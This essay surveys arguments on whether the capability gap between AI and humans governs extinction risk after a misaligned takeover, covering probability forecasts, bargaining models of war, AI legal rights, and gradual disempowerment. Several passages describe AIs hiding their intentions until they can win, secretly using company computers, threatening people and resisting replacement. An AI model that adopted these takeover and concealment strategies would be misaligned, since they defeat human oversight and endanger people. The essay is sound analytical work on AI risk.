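Redwood Research's notes combine these considerations into a forecast, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort and very speculative. All the figures are conditional on misaligned AI having already taken over. Extinction here means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Death includes changing someone into a very different person without their consent, but excludes uploading people who agree to it.

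He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that impatience, rivalry or error defeats it:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. He also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15:

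0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That leaves about a 28 per cent chance that nothing is enough to protect people. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he arrives at a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain why two-fifths of these disasters would leave survivors, though elsewhere he says an AI with no reason to protect people would kill them all. He may be thinking of AIs that would save some people but not most.

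The takeover itself adds a 5 per cent chance of extinction, and an active wish to kill people adds 4. An AI might acquire such a wish because humans feature so heavily in its training, though Greenblatt thinks that after reflection it would probably care about something less specific than the people now alive. The three figures add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share of humanity killed is:

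0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. If we replace it with 12.5 per cent, the middle of the range given by the sceptical reader who put most of the hope in aliens, protection would be missing or insufficient about 89 per cent of the time. If industry killed everyone in the same proportion of those cases as in Greenblatt's figures, it would cause extinction about 48 per cent of the time, and his other two causes would bring the total to about 57 per cent. Changing this one judgement about motives therefore accounts for a large part, though less than half, of the difference between Greenblatt's 25 per cent and MIRI's near-certainty. Experiments on today's models might eventually inform that judgement.

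He has also changed his own estimates. In 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and he later cut this to 20 per cent. He became less optimistic again in the discussion of his 2025 notes, where he raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent.

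In the same discussion he gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI cares enough about people in their own right to spare them, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. The 75 per cent figure also applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more to do something else. If those conditions had only an even chance of holding, the 84 per cent would fall to about 59.

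### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Greenblatt and Christiano both expect deaths during a takeover to fall as the capability gap widens, because a weaker AI is less sure of winning without mass killing. Christiano thinks a weak AI might make threats and then carry them out to get people to back down. Even after winning, it might not be secure enough to leave billions of potential enemies alive. Failed attempts by still weaker AIs could also kill many people.

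A much stronger AI could guard people instead of killing them, and Shulman argued that this would take little energy compared with what human bodies use. An AI might also benefit from restraint if it needed human allies for a while.

Greenblatt found some support in the history of coups, which usually kill only a small part of a country's population. A commenter objected that people who seize a country want subjects to rule, while an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries rich in minerals need few of their citizens, and that mass killing still rarely helps them take power. He also pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI gains control gradually. In the scenario, killing people early would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AI hardly needed to kill them. These examples show that mass killing can be a poor way to take power,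 but the winners in the real cases still needed some people.

The commenter who raised the objection about coups also saw a tension in the argument. Killing is unnecessary only if one AI gets so far ahead, so quickly, that it has nothing to fear from anyone, and Greenblatt thinks such a sudden jump is unlikely. If AI improves more gradually, the first one able to take over may need to kill to be sure of succeeding. But the takeover itself accounts for only 5 of the 25 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk, so an AI strong enough to take over without killing anyone would still leave the risk near 20 per cent, unless its strength also made it more likely to protect people from its industry.

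John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, and estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or decide to remove the threat permanently. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, little would protect the survivors. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also thinks a rogue AI might behave irrationally and kill people even if this greatly harmed its own interests, since today's models often seem confused or malicious when they defy humans.

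His point about resistance is strongest for an AI that humans could still hurt. If the capability gap were so wide that people could do nothing to stop the AI, their resistance would give it little reason to exterminate them.

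## The case that peace depends on the balance of power

An AI that cared nothing about people might still leave them alone if it would lose more than it gained by fighting them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a theory that political scientists use to explain wars between states. Under this theory, peace requires humans to be strong enough that the AI would rather settle with them than fight, so human safety depends directly on the capability gap.

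### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on the same result beforehand and skip the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives the example of two people who can either agree on how to split 100 dollars or each pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

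Now let AI and humanity be the two sides, and let everything they are competing for be worth 1. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability *p*, at a cost of *a* to itself and *h* to humans. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. Both prefer any deal that gives the AI a share between:

p − a and p + h

This set of deals is called the bargaining range. Goldstein uses a simpler version in which war destroys a fixed share of the total, but counting each side's losses separately makes it easier to see whose losses matter.

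If the two sides are evenly matched, with *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, the AI would accept any share above 40 per cent and humans would let it have up to 70 per cent, leaving humans with between 30 and 60 per cent. If the AI is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, with *p* = 0.99 and *a* = 0.001, it would accept nothing below 98.9 per cent, leaving humans with at most about 1 per cent.

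The largest share humans can get is 1 − *p* + *a*, where 1 − *p* is their chance of winning and *a* is the damage they could do to the AI. Their own losses, *h*, affect only the smallest share they would accept. MIRI treats the threat humans pose as a reason for an AI to kill them, but in the bargaining model that threat is why they get a share.

Whether people could live on 1 per cent depends on what is being divided. Farming uses about a third of the world's land, so 1 per cent of the Earth would feed only a small part of today's population. But 1 per cent of the Sun's output is more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In either case, a peaceful settlement on these terms would probably still leave people disempowered.

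### Misjudged strength

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, one reason they might still fight is that they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two people who are each sure of winning both demand at least 80 of the 100 dollars. In the evenly matched case above, suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI won't take less than 0.7 and humans won't give it more than 0.6, so they fight.

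Talking doesn't always resolve disagreements about who would win a war. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But it couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they wouldn't have believed its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI that had found a hidden flaw in military networks would have the same difficulty, since people would repair the flaw as soon as they heard about it.

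Goldstein thinks AI and humans are unusually likely to misjudge each other. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war. Nobody has fought an AI before, and some familiar weapons, such as germs and poison gas, might not harm it. The difficulty of predicting who would win needn't cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure, but AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also not realise they can bargain with it. Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities and war games that involve AI.

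This danger is probably greatest when the two sides are close in strength. An AI that was far ahead could predict the course of a war more accurately, and it could usually show people enough of its strength to convince them without losing its advantage.

### A gap that grows too fast

Two sides that agree exactly on their chances of winning can still go to war if one of them is getting stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. There is a deal that both would prefer to war, but the side getting stronger will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make that side keep its word.

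Suppose AI and humanity divide a total worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and will have an 80 per cent chance next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes everything in both years, and a war in either year costs humans 0.1. If humans wait, the AI can push them down next year to what a war would then be worth to them, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The most it can offer them this year is everything:

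Peace: 1 + 0.1 = 1.1

War now: 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

Humans do better by attacking, even though the AI is offering them everything there is to divide this year. They would do better still if the AI promised to take only 30 per cent in both years, which would give them 1.4. The AI would also prefer this to a war now. But humans could not rely on the promise, because next year the AI could demand more and they would have to give in. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise to only 40 per cent, peace could give humans as much as 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and they would have no reason to attack.

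A fast-growing gap is therefore dangerous in itself, even while it is still narrow and even if neither side is hostile or mistaken. Fearon points out that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. The side that is growing stronger can foresee this and may strike first.

German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk a war because they worried about Russia's growing military power. But Fearon thinks such fears usually lead to war only when combined with other causes. Humanity would also find it harder than a single state to launch a preventive war. Governments would have to shut down AI that their economies relied on, and some might refuse or hope that others would do it.

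Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly be able to improve AI. Sudden jumps are worse for peace than steady growth, because rational rivals can often adjust their deals to a gradual change.

AIs and humans might also have to bargain over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off switch will be weaker in every later negotiation, and so will humans who let an AI improve itself. States have the same problem with territory like the Golan Heights, because whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage. Such things can look impossible to divide, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too.

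One remedy is for the rising side to limit its growth so that the other side has less reason to attack. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capability and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap would reassure people only if they could check that the AI was obeying it.

### Missing focal points

A war that starts for any of these reasons need not kill everyone. Human enemies often limit how they fight, for example by not crossing a river or not using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points and argued that they work because they are obvious to both sides, so each can expect the other to respect them.

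Goldstein represents the choice as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If one side fights a total war while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side prefers limited war as long as it expects the other to hold back. If it expects total war, it does better by fighting one too.

Many of the usual limits on war depend on the two sides being alike. An army may spare enemy cities so that the enemy spares its own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians. Its data centres might be inside human cities, in which case people couldn't attack it without killing other people. It could also release a pathogen without fearing one in return. This last difference seems especially important for extinction, because it removes one of the main reasons human enemies don't use the weapons most likely to kill everybody.

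Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers. The list might work even with a very strange opponent, as long as the AI valued the computers and couldn't move its work elsewhere.

### Where bargaining stops working

Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power, which he calls a wide "middle" of the range. A much weaker AI would pose little threat, and a much stronger one would have no need to consider its losses in a war with humans, like a person stepping on an anthill.

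As *p* approaches 1 and *a* approaches 0, the most that humans can get, 1 − *p* + *a*, also approaches 0. A bargaining range still exists on paper, but people need some minimum share to stay alive. If we call that share *s*, a deal that keeps them alive is available only when:

1 − p + a ≥ s

Once the gap is too wide for this, people depend on the AI having some other motive to spare them.

How long the middle range lasts matters as much as how wide it is. If AI took six months to go from human level to being as far above humans as humans are above ants, bargaining would be possible for six months at most, and the speed of the change would make any deal hard to trust during that time.

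### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law to make peace more attractive. They think AIs and humans would otherwise have strong reasons to attack each other. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would like to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, which gives the AI a reason to resist. They illustrate the conflict with invented payoffs, listing humans first in each pair:

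| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans hold back | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each. If both held back, each would get 3,000. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Giving the AI a simple right not to be switched off wouldn't help either, because humans could withdraw it later and would lose about as much from it as the AI gained.

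Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, much as companies can. An AI could then sell a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time, and a court would make both sides deliver. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

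They leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades will keep it from attacking. If it values each trade less than the one before by a fraction *r*, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ *r* to it, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would attack. The exact figure means little because the payoffs are invented, but the plan clearly needs a patient AI.

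Peace also requires future trade to be worth more than victory. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't make them trust each other, because a dead man can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's solution is to make future trade so valuable that neither side wants to shoot. But past profits don't protect anyone, because at every moment the AI compares the value of future trade with what it could seize. Trade that makes people richer also gives the AI more to seize.

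Even with their figures, war remains possible because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. They think legal rights would help here too, by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Some evidence from human history suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Still, the great powers of Europe traded heavily with each other before 1914 and fought anyway. In all these cases, both sides were human, so neither could expect to become thousands of times more capable than the other.

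Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are extremely powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect rights to help with AIs in between, although such an AI might use its earnings to become extremely powerful. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, and they oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They also raise the possibility of a "dead hand" system that would destroy things the AI wanted if it took over. In the bargaining model, a system that could destroy a tenth of the total would raise humans' maximum share from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, as long as the AI couldn't disable it first.

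In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a collection of forum posts, Matthew Barnett expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy what they need, because working within existing institutions would serve them better than overthrowing them. In a later post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that legal freedoms would also give AIs less reason to deceive people, since they could pursue their goals openly.

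This is plausible for AIs that are not much stronger than humans, but it is less informative about what they would do later. Like Bostrom's AI that wants digits of pi, they might trade honestly only while doing so served their goals. Years of peaceful trade would therefore be weak evidence about how an AI would behave once it no longer needed anything humans could sell.

### What humans could sell

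In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The answer depends partly on whether AIs would keep paying for human work after they had become better at all of it. Economists have a reason to think they might, known as comparative advantage. The side that is worse at every task may still give up less than the other side to do some of them.

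Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Suppose its supply of chips is limited, and in an hour of chip time it can either find 100 primes or steer a robot that repairs 10 servers. A person needs an hour to repair one server and 100 hours to find one prime. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 primes for each server it repairs, while the person gives up only a hundredth of a prime. If the AI gives the person a vaccine formula in exchange for one repair, and the formula took as much chip time as finding 4 primes, the AI can find 6 more primes than if it had done the repair itself.

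If the AI became ten times better at finding primes and no better at repairs, it would give up 100 primes for each repair it did itself, so it would gain even more by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein therefore think trade could continue long after AI had become better than humans at everything.

But comparative advantage shows only that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking what the other has.

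Suppose a person repairs eight servers a day, which saves the original AI 80 primes, but needs land and energy to stay alive. If the AI could use that land and energy to find only 50 more primes a day, it gains 30 a day by leaving them to the person. If better technology raises the 50 to 500, the AI loses 420 a day by leaving them to the person, even though the person works as well as before.

The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. Assuming 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering that area would supply roughly 240 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool more than a hundred of today's AI chips. An AI with plenty of spare chips would therefore have to value one person's work more than everything the chips powered by that land could do.

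An AI short of chips would have less use for land, and people don't need chips to survive. Salib and Goldstein agree that peace depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would end the shortage by building fusion reactors. But that AI would also get better at making chips, and then it would need more energy again. It could also build cheap repair robots, and it would never pay a person more than a robot cost for the same work.

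People who owned land could live on the rent even if nobody wanted their work, but only while AIs respected their property. An AI that no longer needed human workers would have one less reason to do so. People's safety would then depend again on how much damage they could do in a fight.

### Horses, ants, bees and wolves

Horses show what can happen when an animal's work is worth less than the cost of keeping it. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910, after cars arrived. The horses that remained were still useful or had owners who liked them. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. It is less convincing as a forecast for humans, because horses never owned their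 fields and couldn't sue, bargain or fight back. Humans start with all of these advantages, though a wide enough capability gap could make them worthless.

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks this comparison is mostly wrong. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, and we would gladly give them food in return if we could explain what we wanted. AI and humans can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle. Grace accepts, however, that humans might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us.

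Being able to communicate may not be enough either. A sheepdog understands commands and works for rewards, but its owner still decides what it eats, whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down. The owner doesn't need the dog's agreement, so the two don't really trade.

Bees are a more hopeful example. People could kill most of them but have good reason not to, because bees pollinate crops and would be expensive to replace. This protects bees only as long as replacing them costs more than keeping them, and a more capable AI would be better at finding replacements. Being useful also doesn't protect bees from accidents, since farmers who rely on them spray pesticides that kill them.

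In the highlands of Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their herds, even though a wolf could easily kill a young monkey. The wolves hunt rodents there and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, and the geladas may get some protection from other predators. This arrangement doesn't require either side to be kind. But wolves and geladas are fairly close in strength, and neither could easily wipe out the other. They are a good example of peace in Goldstein's middle range, but we can learn little from them about what happens beyond it.

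We can easily overestimate how often strong and weak species live together peacefully, because the species we see today are the ones that survived. The moas, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of the first people arriving.

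## The case that the gap is the wrong measure of the danger

Some researchers doubt that extinction risk depends mainly on how far AI is ahead of humans, because they think a very intelligent AI might still have little power. Others doubt it for the opposite reason. They think AI could destroy or displace humanity without being much more intelligent than people.

### Capability and power

It is an open question whether greater intelligence would give AI the abilities that decide a conflict. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think people answer it too quickly. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into "capability and power", where power means the ability to change one's environment. Training can make an AI more capable, but how much it can change its environment also depends on what people let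 it do.

Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates three stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up, adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a hospital requires a doctor to approve every prescription, a better prescribing program still has to wait for the doctor.

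Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. Even if AI discovered drugs much faster, for instance, clinical trials would still take years. They also think test scores make AI look closer to automating research than it is, because its performance on real work is uneven. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials.

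The drug example also shows a weakness in the argument. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slow trials as permanent, and ask whether simulations and better regulation could speed them up. Bottlenecks like this offer limited protection if people are trying to remove them. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profit and the race between the United States and China will speed up adoption. A misaligned AI also wouldn't seek a regulator's approval for something it was doing in secret. Slow adoption would leave it with fewer machines and institutions to exploit at first, which could matter a great deal, but it could then try to acquire more.

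### What one clever mind can do

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that individual cleverness explains why humans dominate other animals. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has this power because other people have accumulated knowledge and equipment, and because he can coordinate with millions of strangers. An AI with human intelligence and none of these advantages would be in Alice's position.

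Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. But a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person still shouldn't be able to do what takes a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The exceptions are problems that depend on the single best mind. If no mathematician can solve a problem, a million mathematicians may not solve it either, so the first AI that can solve it is ahead of all of them.

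AIs might also have few legal rights, and people might not trust them. If people own the AIs and sell their work, the owners get the proceeds. Grace finds that intelligence brings only modest advantages even among humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI slightly cleverer than people would quickly win. We can infer less about superintelligence from this, because no human can think thousands of times faster than other humans or make a million copies of themselves.

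Humans will also have AI tools, so Grace compares AI agents with people who use the best tools available. As an invented example, suppose an AI agent can find and repair a flaw in a computer network in one day, while engineers need three days with AI tools and 1,000 days without them. The agent is a thousand times faster than unaided humans but only three times faster than the people it would face. A smaller effective gap would also give people more time to notice that they were losing control and respond.

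This works only if people can trust their tools. If the best tools were misaligned, they might help the AI people were trying to stop. Some abilities may also be impossible to train without producing an agent. Grace expects agents to keep a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations, and a war would be one of those.

Grace's last objection is that the usual argument for AI risk would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from human welfare, seek power, and do things no individual could, but few people expect them to kill everyone. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. Grace answers that the argument for AI risk should then include this difference, since its conclusion would depend largely on it. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

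### What the AI is connected to

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes the "central system" that makes decisions from the "peripheral systems" outside it that carry them out. He argues that a superintelligence would be only as dangerous as its peripheral systems. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he was able to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security services.

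Sotos argues that a superintelligence would merely join the people who can already end civilisation. Suppose *N* people have that ability and each has a probability *P* of using it in any year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is:

T = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × P)

With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, *T* is 231 years. Adding one superintelligence with the same probability would shorten *T* by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 such people, adding it would shorten *T* by less than seven hours.

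These results depend on the superintelligence being no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he calculates is equivalent to about 50,000 more of these people. Adding this AI to his world of 3,000 people would cut *T* from 231 years to about 13, although he thinks a large number of such people is a likelier and more immediate danger. His formula therefore makes superintelligence unimportant only if it is fairly harmless or humanity is already in extreme danger. Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, which means many of these disasters would leave survivors.

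One reply to Sotos is that people are connecting AI to the systems that worry him. He counts words as a peripheral system, so any AI that people can talk to already has one. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), cites examples of people giving authority to much simpler machines. Trading algorithms contributed to a 2010 crash in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear weapons if its leaders were killed, although officers in a bunker reportedly kept the final decision.

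A superintelligence could also acquire new connections. Sotos accepts that it might invent peripheral systems, but notes that even a brilliant plan may need physical objects that take time to make, and that people could stop it in the meantime. This is a good reason to make laboratories, weapons and power grids harder to misuse. Such safeguards would help less against an AI that hid its intentions until everything was ready.

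### Defeat by numbers

Sotos believes people with specialised software can already end civilisation. If so, the world could be in great danger without any superintelligence. The second group of researchers thinks AI itself could be that dangerous without being far more intelligent than humans.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money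 and rent more computers. The estimate depends on how much computing power the training takes, so an AI that needed less for training would start with fewer copies if each copy still needed as much to run.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution. In the meantime, people would install them in companies, robots and weapons. The AIs could persuade or threaten human allies into renting property for them, or secretly use a company's computers while appearing to work for it. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet.

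The copies would have to cooperate. Billions of AIs with conflicting goals might fight each other or side with humans. Copies of one AI would probably share more goals than a random group of people, but if each copy wanted power for itself, they would be rivals.

Karnofsky's argument partly answers Grace's point about the Manhattan Project, since a hundred thousand copies of an AI could do the work of a hundred thousand people if they could divide it as well as people do. Comparing one AI with one human could therefore badly underestimate the danger. The capability gap is still relevant, because the number of copies is part of it.

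Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument supports loss of control more directly than extinction. AIs of roughly human ability would also have a reason to keep many people alive, because they would need human workers until robots could replace them.

### Extinction without human-level AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They call AI "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. Prepotent AI is also "unsurvivable" if it would create conditions in which humans couldn't live.

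"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" compares one kind of prepotent AI to a virus. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI might copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too fast for people to intervene. Another might persuade nations to give it control of their resources. A third could outperform the world's best scientists and engineers combined, though that would be a wide capability gap.

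Such AI might kill everyone because humans need the right air, temperature, water and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Critch and Krueger think that any particular way of making the Earth unliveable is unlikely, but that at least one is much more likely to happen because there are so many.

As with MIRI's three reasons why an AI would kill people, though, these dangers could all disappear together, since an AI that protected the air would probably protect the water too. Critch and Krueger also compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be unliveable, but people would design this AI to work on a planet where they live. Critch and Krueger accept that the chance of survival depends on how careful the AI's developers are, and they don't estimate that chance.

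Of the arguments that extinction doesn't require a wide gap in intelligence, this one describes the most direct path to extinction. But AI would still have to be far ahead of people in some ability, or they could stop it. The virus comparison also leaves out the need for hardware. A program can copy itself quickly, but each copy needs a computer, and people still run the factories that make computers. An AI less intelligent than humans would struggle to take over that entire supply chain.

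### Dangerous technologies in more hands

Nielsen assumes that superintelligence exists, but he thinks it could be disastrous even if humans kept control of it. He focuses on how much power it gives to whoever uses it. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. Nobody knows of one, but AI that accelerates science might discover one. Useful and dangerous knowledge can be hard to separate. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics as well as to nuclear weapons.

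Making AI obedient wouldn't solve this problem, because an obedient AI could help someone who wanted to cause a disaster. Developers can add safeguards, but other people may remove them or build AI without them. Few people want to end the world, though members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an apocalypse in the 1990s. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they usually lack.

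Sotos's formula shows how this could increase the risk without an AI takeover. If AI raised the number of people able to end civilisation from 3,000 to 30,000, and each person's chance of doing it stayed the same, *T* would fall from 231 years to 23. The AI would only need to be good at the relevant task, not superintelligent.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies deal with dangers as they appear, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. He doubts it would work if AI improved too suddenly. Even experts can misjudge new technology, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Nielsen also argues against his own view. People in 5000 BC would have expected disaster if they had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and governments improved too. AI could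 also help people defend themselves. The danger would then depend mostly on whether defences improved as fast as the means of attack.

Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Extinction is much harder to cause. RAND researchers who studied the question in 2025 thought it would be extremely difficult even for someone who wanted it. Misuse of AI therefore seems more likely to cause mass deaths than extinction, although war and the collapse of food supplies could kill many of the survivors. Such a disaster also needn't involve people losing control to AI.

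### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but these controls may weaken when governments and companies no longer depend on their work. For instance, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

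No AI has to plan this. A company that replaces its managers with better and cheaper AI may take business from one that doesn't, and governments may face similar pressure from rival states. Changes in one area can make the others worse. For example, companies run by AI might use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-generated media makes the changes more acceptable to voters. This also matters for Grace's comparison with corporations, because the people who now restrain companies from inside might no longer work there.

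*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI removes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. The capability gap needn't be wide for this to happen, because AI only has to do most work well and cheaply enough for organisations to prefer it to people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even their basic needs. They think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

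If everyone lost their wages, some people could still live off their property, grow their own food or get support from governments. For everyone to die, an economy run by AI would also have to take the land and resources these people depended on. Because extinction requires this extra step, the argument is stronger for a permanent loss of control than for extinction.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts describe a society moving towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it. People react to what they think is coming, just as bank customers who expect a collapse withdraw their money. Fear of losing control could therefore produce mass movements, new laws or major conflict well before AI had replaced most workers.

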